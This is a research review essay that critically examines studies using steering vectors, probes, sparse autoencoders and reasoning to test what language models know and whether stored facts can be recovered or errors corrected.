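Liu tried 29 settings of fixed steering vectors on Llama, using 1,273 new questions. Some vectors were differences in means, pointing from wrong attempts toward right ones, computed separately for each error type or averaged over all three. Others came from a probe's weights, from activations at the end of the question, or from combinations of several directions. Some settings changed up to five layers at once.

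None of these settings reliably improved accuracy. The largest gain was 1.8 percentage points, which is within the range expected by chance. The table shows some of the settings alongside two other interventions, directional ablation and a small trained network.

| Intervention in Llama | Change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector matched to the error type | −0.2 points | 32% | 17% |
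| Adding the average of the three vectors | −12.1 points | 28% | 34% |
| Adding an end-of-question vector | +1.6 points | 35% | 16% |
| Removing the OT direction | −3.6 points | 31% | 21% |
| Small trained network | +2.8 points | 33% | 12% |

Steering Llama with the matched vectors corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 correct ones wrong, so the net change was near zero. The share of wrong answers corrected is nearly the same in every row, including the one where accuracy fell by 12 points. I suspect many of these corrections happened because steering disturbed the model enough to produce another attempt, which will often be right on a question the model can sometimes answer correctly. Accuracy without steering ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between most runs, so comparing two unsteered runs answer by answer would help check this.

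These tests also included few of the errors that steering had the best chance of correcting. Liu ran them at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most probable token and answers most OT questions correctly without steering. In a sample with equal numbers of OT, KD and RCB questions, KD made up 69% of the wrong attempts at this temperature. The overall accuracy therefore doesn't measure how many OT errors steering corrected. But at a temperature of 0.8, as in the original sampling, steering still lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on 300 questions.

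Asking the model repeatedly worked much better than steering. When Liu took the most common of ten answers, accuracy rose by 7.4 points. Voting corrects every OT error by definition, because the right answer has at least six of the ten votes, so only the overall gain is a finding. The advantage over steering makes sense, because an OT error is a chance mistake by a model that usually answers correctly, and there may be no stable false answer for a vector to weaken.

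### What the 88% overlap measures

Liu attributes the failure to entanglement, in which the model also needs the direction that marks an error to produce its answers. Frank gave the same kind of explanation for Qwen3-8B's invented history. The main supporting figure is the OT direction's overlap with "task-critical computation", which is 88% in Llama and 85% in Qwen.

The calculation behind it measures something narrower. Liu averages the vectors for the three error types and computes what share of each vector's squared length lies along that average. If the three vectors have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones), the share is

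(1 + 2c) / 3

Even three unrelated vectors would "overlap" by 33%, because each one is part of the average. In Llama the mean cosine is 0.82, which gives (1 + 1.64)/3 = 88%, the published figure. This figure shows that the three error directions resemble one another, which isn't surprising because all three point from wrong medical answers to right ones. The figure doesn't measure how similar any of them is to the computation that produces an answer.

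The harm done by removing the OT direction is better evidence. Directional ablation of it at one layer corrected 131 answers but broke 177, which is the 3.6-point loss. (The abstract calls the method LEACE, which is a more elaborate way to erase a concept, but according to a footnote, the full version has not been tested.) Removing ten random directions changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average on a subset of 300 questions. But random directions capture very little of an activation, as in Frank's controls, so removing one probably disturbs the model much less than removing the OT direction. Removing a variant of the OT direction, adjusted for the spread within each group, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be chance.

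The 12.1-point loss from the shared vector is harder to dismiss, since this vector was supposed to point toward right answers. Steering also shifted Llama's choices toward a single answer letter. However, the same kind of vector raised Qwen's accuracy by an insignificant 0.5 and 0.8 points at two steering strengths. If entanglement caused the damage in Llama, it's odd that a nearly identical overlap caused none in Qwen.

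Liu acknowledges that the direction might be necessary for correct reasoning, in which case removing it would do damage even if nothing else were mixed into it. Either way, the damage shows the effect of intervening on this direction in Llama, not that the right answers are missing.

The result for the small network in the last row of the table suggests that part of the problem is the fixed vector. The network computes a different change for each activation, so it can leave right answers alone more often. Liu trained it on other questions to move activations from OT errors toward the average for right answers, so it could not carry the answers to the test questions. Accuracy was 69.7% with the network and 66.8% without it (p = 0.025). I wouldn't put much weight on a gain of this size until someone repeats it, because an unsteered run in another of Liu's comparisons reached 68.9% with slightly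 different prompt tokenization.

### Withholding answers instead of correcting them

The activations were somewhat useful after the model had answered. Liu trained a probe at layer 21 to predict whether a finished answer was correct, so that the model could withhold doubtful ones. The probe's AUC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This is weak. If the model answers only the 60% of questions with the highest scores, its accuracy rises from 66.8% to 72.3%, but it withholds about 509 answers, most of which would have been correct (roughly 298 right and 211 wrong).

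The probe beat the best measure based on the model's output probabilities, which reached 0.569. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. Agreement among ten answers gave 0.804 but took ten times as much compute. None of these methods requires the model to have learned to abstain, because an outside filter determines when to withhold an answer.

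### Missed emergencies and a choice of tools

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) also found that steering was weak, even though their probe looked nearly perfect. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the 144. The probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

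That figure probably overstates the model's knowledge. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would reach about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues tried several steering methods on the same 79 missed hazards, which makes their comparison of methods more useful. One method used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Setting the 20 features most associated with hazards to their levels in correctly flagged cases corrected none of the misses and caused no new ones among the 65 hazards the model had flagged correctly. Another method added a vector pointing from missed cases toward flagged ones. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but caused four new ones among the 65. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five,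 while a random direction corrected seven.

These counts cover only hazardous cases, so a vector that made the model raise an alarm about every patient would get a perfect score. Still, anyone who tested only the autoencoder would have reported that nothing could correct these errors, but a stronger intervention of another kind corrected a quarter of them.

### Answers that the model could refute

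In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied what they call retraction, in which a model takes back a wrong answer in the same reply without being asked. Retraction is less demanding than correcting a medical answer because the model doesn't have to find the right one.

Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". The other asks for a child of someone known mainly as a celebrity's parent. They collected wrong answers, such as "Hillary Clinton", and then asked the model separate checking questions, such as where Hillary Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to the checking questions contradicted it. They then showed the model the original question followed by the wrong answer, as though it had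 just given that answer, and let it continue writing.

The models seldom took back their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retracted 26% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions and 15% to the family questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct retracted 11% and 3%, and OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, retracted 13% and 1.5%.

The checking questions show that the model can reject its answer, not that it knows the right one. A model that places Clinton's birth in Chicago can use that fact to rule her out, but not to name a politician from New York. The gap between rejecting a wrong answer and knowing the right one is wider for the family questions. Earlier work had shown that models can often name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name. These are therefore errors despite knowledge only in the sense that the model knows its answers are wrong.

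### Probing and steering "belief"

To find out why the models did not retract answers they could refute, Yang and Jia trained a probe on 2,400 trivia and science answers from other datasets, half right and half wrong, using the activations just after each answer. They treat the probe's output as a measure of whether the model believes its answer at that moment. On the models' own answers, the probe predicted retraction much better than it predicted correctness. They conclude that a model fails to retract a wrong answer because it believes the answer at that moment.

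They then made a difference-in-means vector from the same outside data and added or subtracted it only at the last token of the answer. This had a very large effect. The table shows the results for Llama on the birthplace questions as counts, calculated from the published rates and a test set of 601 wrong and 601 right answers.

| Condition | Wrong answers taken back | Right answers taken back |
|---|---|---|
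| No steering | 155 | 17 |
| Steering toward "this is right" | 4 | 0 |
| Steering toward "this is wrong" | 557 | 523 |
| The word "is" added after the answer, no steering | 345 | 73 |
| Steering direction chosen by a second probe | 446 | 108 |
| Fine-tuning on labelled examples | 508 | 142 |

Steering toward "this is wrong" made Llama take back 93% of its wrong answers and 87% of its right ones. The vector controls whether the model takes back an answer, almost regardless of whether the answer is right. This is to be expected, because the vector is the same for every question.

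Part of the effect is that the model keeps writing. Llama ended its reply right after the answer 74% of the time without steering, but only 0.2% of the time when steered toward "wrong". The steered model went on to add details such as a birthplace, which gave it something to check the answer against. Adding the word "is" after the answer, so that the model couldn't stop there, more than doubled the number of wrong answers it retracted, while it retracted fairly few right ones. The same word made no difference on the family questions, so it isn't a general remedy.

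Steering also changed the content that later tokens drew from the answer. In attention, weights set how much one token draws from another, and values are the content it draws. With "is" in place, Yang and Jia copied only the steered values into an unsteered Llama and got the full effect on the birthplace questions. Copying the attention weights of the 48 heads that steering affected most had very little effect.

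I'm less convinced that "belief" is the right word for what the probe reads. In the fifth row of the table, a second probe, trained on answers to the same kind of question, classified each answer as right or wrong, and that classification determined which way to steer. The second probe was 82% accurate on that kind of question. If a probe can detect wrong answers from the activations, the model isn't simply convinced that they are right, and the first probe may just be reading a direction that doesn't carry this information. However, some of the right answers in these datasets came from an answer key and not from the model, so the second probe could partly be detecting which names the model would have produced by itself.

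The second probe also accounts for most of the benefit in that row. Once it has classified an answer as wrong, steering is one way to report that result, but software could also just print a warning.

### Taking back a wrong answer and finding the right one

The results on people don't include how often a retraction led to a correct replacement. In one example, when asked for a poet born in Panama City, the steered Llama took back Giannina Braschi, said she was born in San Juan, and named nobody else. In another, when asked for a television actor born in Johannesburg, the steered OLMo took back Sterling K. Brown and offered Sharlto Copley instead.

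Yang and Jia did count final answers in a small test on school mathematics. They took 188 problems that Llama had got wrong, had GPT-4.1 mark the first mistaken token in each solution, and steered toward "this is wrong" at that token and the nine before it. The model then reached the correct answer in 71 cases (38%). In one case, it had originally calculated the time to download the remaining 60% of a file, although the download had to restart from the beginning. With steering, it corrected the mistake and recalculated using the full 200 gigabytes.

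Steering the opposite way, toward "this is right", also led to the correct answer in 33 cases, so some of the 71 must come from disturbing the solution at a critical point, much as in the medical tests. The method also relied on another model to locate the mistake. In a mathematics problem, everything the model needs to correct itself is in the prompt or can be calculated from it, so a second try has a good chance of success, whereas a model that has withdrawn the answer "Hillary Clinton" still has to recall the right name.

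### What failed steering says about knowledge

The medical and retraction experiments used similar vectors on models of similar size, but steering achieved nothing overall in the medical experiments and controlled the model's behaviour almost completely in the retraction experiments. A single direction can make a model retract an answer because a retraction takes the same few words whatever the question was. Correcting diagnoses requires a different change for each patient, and the two thirds of answers that are already right must stay the same.

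As with the trivia questions, failed steering is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Llama had answered every OT question correctly at least 60% of the time, yet no fixed vector reliably improved its score.

Even when steering makes a model retract an answer, the retraction is not evidence that the model knew the answer was wrong, because the same steering also made Llama retract 523 correct answers. Before counting a retraction as recovered knowledge, one would have to check that the same vector does not make the model retract correct answers.

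## Facts a model stores but does not say

The model may have stored the answers to some of the trivia questions that Simhi and colleagues labelled unknown because it got them wrong in all six attempts. Two teams from Google Research and the Technion, with some members in common, have tried to measure how often models store facts that they fail to produce. The first team used the activations of small open models to score candidate answers. The second tested mostly commercial models, comparing their answers to a question asked alone with their answers when it came with a passage they had probably seen in training.

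### Scoring the candidates for one question

Gekhman and colleagues measure ranking by the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. Among other questions, they asked Gemma-2-9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two correct candidates and four incorrect ones give eight pairs to rank.

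| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

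The model gives "Volvo" a higher probability than every incorrect candidate except "BMW", but it doesn't give "Volvo Buses" a higher probability than any of them, so its knowledge score is 3/8 of the pairs. When the model judges each candidate instead, the score is 5/8, not counting the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues call the first two scores external because they depend only on the model's output probabilities. They call the probe's score internal, and say the model has hidden knowledge if an internal score measures more knowledge than the best external score over a whole set of questions.

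A perfect ranking can be weaker evidence than it seems. The probe scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group", and it gave every candidate less than 0.5, so as an ordinary classifier it would have rejected all six. Both correct answers also repeat the word "Volvo" from the question, so a scorer that just ranked answers with that word higher would also get 8 of 8. Ruling out explanations like that requires many questions.

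### Right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions for each of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each question was about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. For each question, the team collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers. These did not include the right answer for 64% of the questions, so the team added it from the dataset.

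The probe measured more knowledge than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to an increase from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's own judgement of whether an answer was correct. Llama judged answers comparatively well, so much of the knowledge it stored but rarely generated could be recovered by showing it candidate answers and asking whether each was correct.

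On 56% of the questions, the model gave a wrong answer in all 1,000 samples. On 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate. If both percentages refer to the same set of questions, the model fully "knew" about one in six of the answers it never produced in 1,000 tries.

This knowledge is hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the list raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing those answers.

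### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might add knowledge that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues made it unlikely that the probe had learned the test answers by removing the test questions from its 2,000 training questions. For marriages, they also checked that no one asked about in training was the answer to a test question, since learning who one person married also answers the question about their spouse. Halving the training set made little difference, which suggests that the probe was learning a general pattern rather than a list of facts.

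The probe could still learn a general pattern that doesn't track whether an answer is right. If the right answers in training came from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, it could learn to detect whether the model knows the subject. The team avoided this by using one right and one wrong answer to each question, and only questions that the model normally answers correctly.

The probe could also have learned which answers the model gives high probability, because each right answer in its training data was the model's most probable one. But this can't explain the probe's results on answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, since the model gives them very low probabilities.

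The probe may also have learned, in part, what a tidy dataset entry looks like, and this is harder to rule out. In training, every right answer matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which can produce odd or garbled names. Such a probe would favor the right answer in the never-sampled cases, because it is the only candidate that came from the dataset.

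The tidiness of the right answers probably doesn't explain the result by itself, because many of the wrong candidates were ordinary names too. The appendix implies that each question about a spouse had more than 200 different candidates on average, so random scoring would rank the right one first less than once in 200 questions. Adding right answers from other questions as decoys would show how much an answer's form matters.

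Poor labels are another possible source of error. Villuri and colleagues found that rough rules for marking answers can create a signal for a probe to detect, even when the model has no hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues used a larger language model to mark the answers, checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand, and estimated its accuracy at above 99%. Exact matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, mostly because of differences in wording.

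*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model will answer a question correctly. If these probes work as well as probes trained on the answering model's own activations, they are probably detecting something about the question, such as how famous its subject is. Researchers could adapt this control to this experiment by ranking the candidate answers with a probe on another model and measuring how much of the gap remains.

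### How a loose test inflates the estimate

A looser test gives a much larger estimate of hidden knowledge. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as stored if any of the few tokens the model rates most probable when it answers shares at least three consecutive characters with the right answer. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% when only the top token counted and 57.9% when the top five did.

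Three matching characters are weak evidence of knowledge, because a token such as "Mar" would count as knowing Martin, Maria or Marseille. Chance matches also become more common as the test allows more tokens, and Tao and colleagues allowed up to 100 in their main comparison of models.

Tao and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing because the model has to produce the answer. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure", and they then blocked the tokens for that reply. On the best-known DBpedia subjects, this raised the share of right answers from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B. The models had therefore sometimes replied "unsure" when they could give the right answer. Blocking "unsure" also forces a model to answer when it lacks the fact, so it will produce more confabulations.

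### Separating storage from recall

Outsiders can't train probes on commercial models because they can't access the activations. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues designed a test that uses only the model's answers (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026). They reasoned that Wikipedia was probably in every model's training data, so a model that has stored a fact should be able to complete it when given the words before it in the article.

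Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The test works like this:

1. **Storage.** The model gets the start of the article, up to "along with bassist", and has to continue it. In a second version, a direct question follows the passage. The fact counts as encoded, which is their word for stored, if the model passes either version.
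2. **Recall.** The model gets four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two work in reverse, giving the bassist and asking for the band. The fact counts as known only if the model passes all four.
3. **Reasoning.** The model gets the recall questions again, but can write out its reasoning before it answers. The storage questions never allow this, because the model might then work out a fact that it had not stored.

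The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. The model answers every question eight times, and passes a question if more than half of the answers that can be marked right or wrong are correct.

Calderon and colleagues tested eight Google models (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and four sizes of Gemma 3) and five OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini). Both companies have released newer models since. The table gives the results for six of the 13 models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of encoded facts that a model couldn't recall directly but recovered by reasoning.

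| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 21% |
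| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 11% |

The rows leave out the 1% or less of facts that failed the storage test but that the model answered after reasoning.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 98% and 95% of the facts, so most of their failures on this benchmark were failures of recall. Between the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion weights, and the largest, with 27 billion, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%. But the share that was stored and could not be recalled when asked rose from 13% to 32%.

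These figures overstate how often a model fails an ordinary question about a stored fact, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only about 65%. About half of its recall failures therefore come from also requiring the two reverse questions.

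The storage test may also count some good guesses as stored facts. The passages average over 100 words, and a larger model can make better use of them to guess. Calderon and colleagues had a model select facts that are hard to guess, but they could measure the remaining guesswork more directly by running the test on articles about events that happened after the tested model's training ended.

Nobody outside the companies can check that these articles were in the training data. *LUMOS* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of research on what models know, whether it relies on answers or on activations. It is safer to assume that Wikipedia was included than most other sources, but using it also makes the test easy. A figure of 98% for encyclopedia facts doesn't mean that a model has stored the birthplace of a private citizen like Brenda Johnston.

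### Rare facts and reversed questions

Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were hard to recall even when the models had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, a gap of five points. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The smaller Gemma models much more often lacked the rare facts altogether.

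Models also had trouble with reversed questions. Earlier research had shown that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is, a failure called the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts when the question was reversed and 82.9% when it was direct. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine.

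Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the connection in both directions and only fail to retrieve it in one. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model has stored, because it can also reach the right answer by eliminating wrong options. For example, one wrong option in the question about Bobby Paterson's band is Friends Again, which the question itself mentions as a different band.

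The team compared question wordings close to the article with more conversational ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. New prompts did change many answers in the trivia experiments, but those prompts added misleading examples, stories or instructions and did not just rephrase the question. Two wordings can also have the same success rate even if the model recalls some facts with one and not the other.

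### How much reasoning recovers

Reasoning models recovered about 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. If reasoning only helped models make better guesses or work out answers from other facts, the difference would probably be smaller. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. It added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones in Gemini 3 Pro, and reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine points to two.

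Calderon and colleagues found that, when models trained to reason did so, they answered a larger share of questions correctly nearly every time. Reasoning might make answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by chance, but greater variety alone can't explain this increase. In the Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step, reasoning produced more occasional right answers but fewer consistent ones. The benefit may therefore depend on training, though these groups of models also differ in other ways.

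In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a similar benefit in open models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an accuracy of 60.1% on TriviaQA when it reasoned before answering and 45.2% when it was made to skip the reasoning. With reasoning, Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy rose from 41.4% to 55.1%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only about one point. Some of the difference may arise because answering without reasoning is unusual for models trained to reason.

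Ma and Hewitt then rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for right answers to other TriviaQA questions. This raised its accuracy on the test questions to 70.0%, although its reasoning was only slightly longer and often reached the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA, which has much harder questions, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. A model of this size probably hasn't stored most of those facts, but the experiment can't rule out that it has stored them and still can't recall them.

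### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

Reasoning can help a model answer simple factual questions, such as who the tenth king of Nepal was, even though they don't require several steps of logic. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning switched on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the chance that at least one was right. Reasoning raised that chance for every model and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that need several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

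Part of the effect comes from extra computation. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless text raised accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit doesn't come only from putting the model in its reasoning mode. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers to work on the question. Adding filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which more of it lowered accuracy.

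Ordinary reasoning reached 27.9%, so for a single answer the filler provided most of the gain. Over many samples, the filler fell short of ordinary reasoning, which suggests that the content of the reasoning also matters.

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the team had a model list the facts mentioned in it and remove any statement that gave the answer. They then switched reasoning off and put the list in the prompt. Over many samples, this recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked much better than filler of the same length. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With a list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra, but with filler it named the seventh king.

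The lists could still contain the right name, because the team removed it only where the text presented it as the answer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the name appearing in the lists. But the model had produced the name itself, so the information still came from its weights.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of attempts were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. The difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They estimate that using only attempts with true facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but they checked the facts by web search, which could often have found the answer too.

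### What this means for "unknown" labels and for steering

A label of "not known" based on a few samples is provisional. On WikiProfile, 36% of the facts that Gemma 3 4B didn't know without reasoning were encoded, as were 53% of those that Gemma 3 12B didn't know. The models in the trivia experiment were between these two in size. The same percentages wouldn't apply to the trivia experiment's unknown group, because the models had failed those questions six times out of six, whereas a WikiProfile fact counted as unknown if the model failed just one question in four. But the percentages make it plausible that stored facts account for some of the "unknown" answers that steering corrected.

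Researchers could improve such labels by letting the model reason, showing it the candidates, or giving it the start of the relevant article. The article is useful for diagnosis but not as a repair, since anyone who has it can give the model the answer directly.

Reasoning may recover stored facts that a fixed vector fails to recover because it can bring up different information for each question, such as the kings of Nepal for one and a band's early history for another, while the vector makes the same change every time. The filler experiment complicates this explanation, because "Let me think" is also the same for every question. However, the filler gives the model more computation, which a vector added to a single pass does not.

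The recovery rates for steering on TriviaQA and for reasoning on WikiProfile are not comparable because the models, questions and causes of failure differed. None of these studies tested both steering vectors and reasoning.

An open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, such as Qwen3-32B, would allow a direct comparison of a fixed vector, filler text and ordinary reasoning. Researchers could use WikiProfile to find facts that the model has encoded but doesn't recall directly, then try each method on them. Facts that failed the storage test would serve as a control for lucky guesses, and facts the model already recalls would show whether a method breaks correct answers.

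## Questions about people and places the model does not recognise

Writing out its reasoning can help a model produce a fact it has stored. It can't help with the early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, because the disease does not exist. It also can't help with Brenda Johnston's birthplace, which is a real fact, if the model never learned it. In both cases, steering can at most replace a made-up answer with "I don't know".

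Steering can work on these questions only if the model has an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, and if changing that signal changes what the model writes. Several teams have found such a signal in small models, but their results differ on how much changing it affects the answer.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for any one activation:

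x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction from the dictionary, each a is the amount of that direction in x, and b is a constant. The directions stay the same for every text, while the amounts change and are mostly zero. Training penalises a poor match to x and the number of nonzero amounts. For "Michael Jordan", the few directions in use might stand for basketball, a personal name and a familiar entity. Researchers call each direction a feature. Raising a feature's amount by α adds αd to the activation, which is the same operation as steering with a vector.

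The team took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database, and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model may guess some facts and fail to recall others, so the unknown group may include entities whose facts the model had learned but failed to recall.

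They then scored every feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, or the reverse. A hypothetical feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-weight model, scores levelled off after about layer 9.

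The chosen "unknown" feature responds to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" (given as a Beatles song), while the "known" feature responds to the real names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown features were active more often and the known features less often, as expected if the features track what each model has learned.

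Steering with the unknown feature made the 2-billion-weight Gemma chat model refuse nearly all of 100 test questions about unknown entities, whatever the entity type. Changing the weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight version and in Llama-3.1-8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant. The model therefore distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones before assistant training, and that training seems to have connected the existing signal to refusal.

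Raising the same unknown feature also makes the model refuse when it knows the answer. The model said Akron, Ohio when asked where LeBron James was born, but with the feature raised it replied that it couldn't provide real-time information such as birthplaces. A birthplace is not real-time information, so the model's stated reason for refusing may be wrong even when it is right to refuse.

The strength of steering also matters. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which they asked a Gemma chat model where Leo Barnhorst, a real basketball player, was born.

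| Steering strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to real-time information |
| 400 | Could not find any information about him |
| 500 | Takes him for a professional soccer player |
| 1,200 | Broken text |

The main experiments used strengths from 400 to 550, which add a vector about twice as long as the activation itself. A strength of 500 is within that range, but the reply replaces a false birthplace with a false profession.

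### What the features do to recall

In Gemma, the attention heads that carry facts from an entity's name to the end of the prompt attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the unknown feature at a known name, attention to that name fell, and when they raised the known feature, attention increased. Steering toward "unknown" therefore weakens the route by which the model would retrieve an answer, as well as prompting a stock refusal.

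Raising the known feature doesn't help if the model has nothing to retrieve. Without steering, the model declined to say when the player Wilson Brown was born, but with the known feature raised, it called him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The team describes Brown as non-existent, so the model made up the date.

Steering the features had less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted this only slightly. A model can therefore contain a usable signal that an entity is unfamiliar and still answer wrongly when asked directly whether it knows that entity.

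### A familiar name without the fact behind it

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers traced how features influence one another as the model produces an answer, and found that a circuit leading to "I don't have enough information" is on by default. When a question mentions a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit, and the model answers. When the question mentions an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model declines.

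To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features, or weakened the features for unknown names or for being unable to answer. Claude then said fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. This matches what happened with Wilson Brown in Gemma, although Claude declines by default, while the small Gemma models often answer questions about unfamiliar names.

The mechanism also explains some fabrications that occur without any intervention. If the model has seen a name often enough to recognise it but never learned the fact needed to answer the question, the known-entity features may still switch off the refusal. The model then makes up a plausible answer.

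This account is based on close study of a few prompts. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Understanding a single circuit takes a few hours of human work. The account shows one way a model can fabricate an answer, but not how many of its false answers arise this way.

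A steering vector built from recognition will not easily repair such an error. Weakening the known-entity features might make the model decline to answer, but it could also stop the model from giving facts it does know about the same person. Ferrando and colleagues' labels have the same limitation. A film counts as known if Gemma gets two facts about it right, but the list of facts includes the cast, the screenwriter and the running time, and Gemma may not know the running time.

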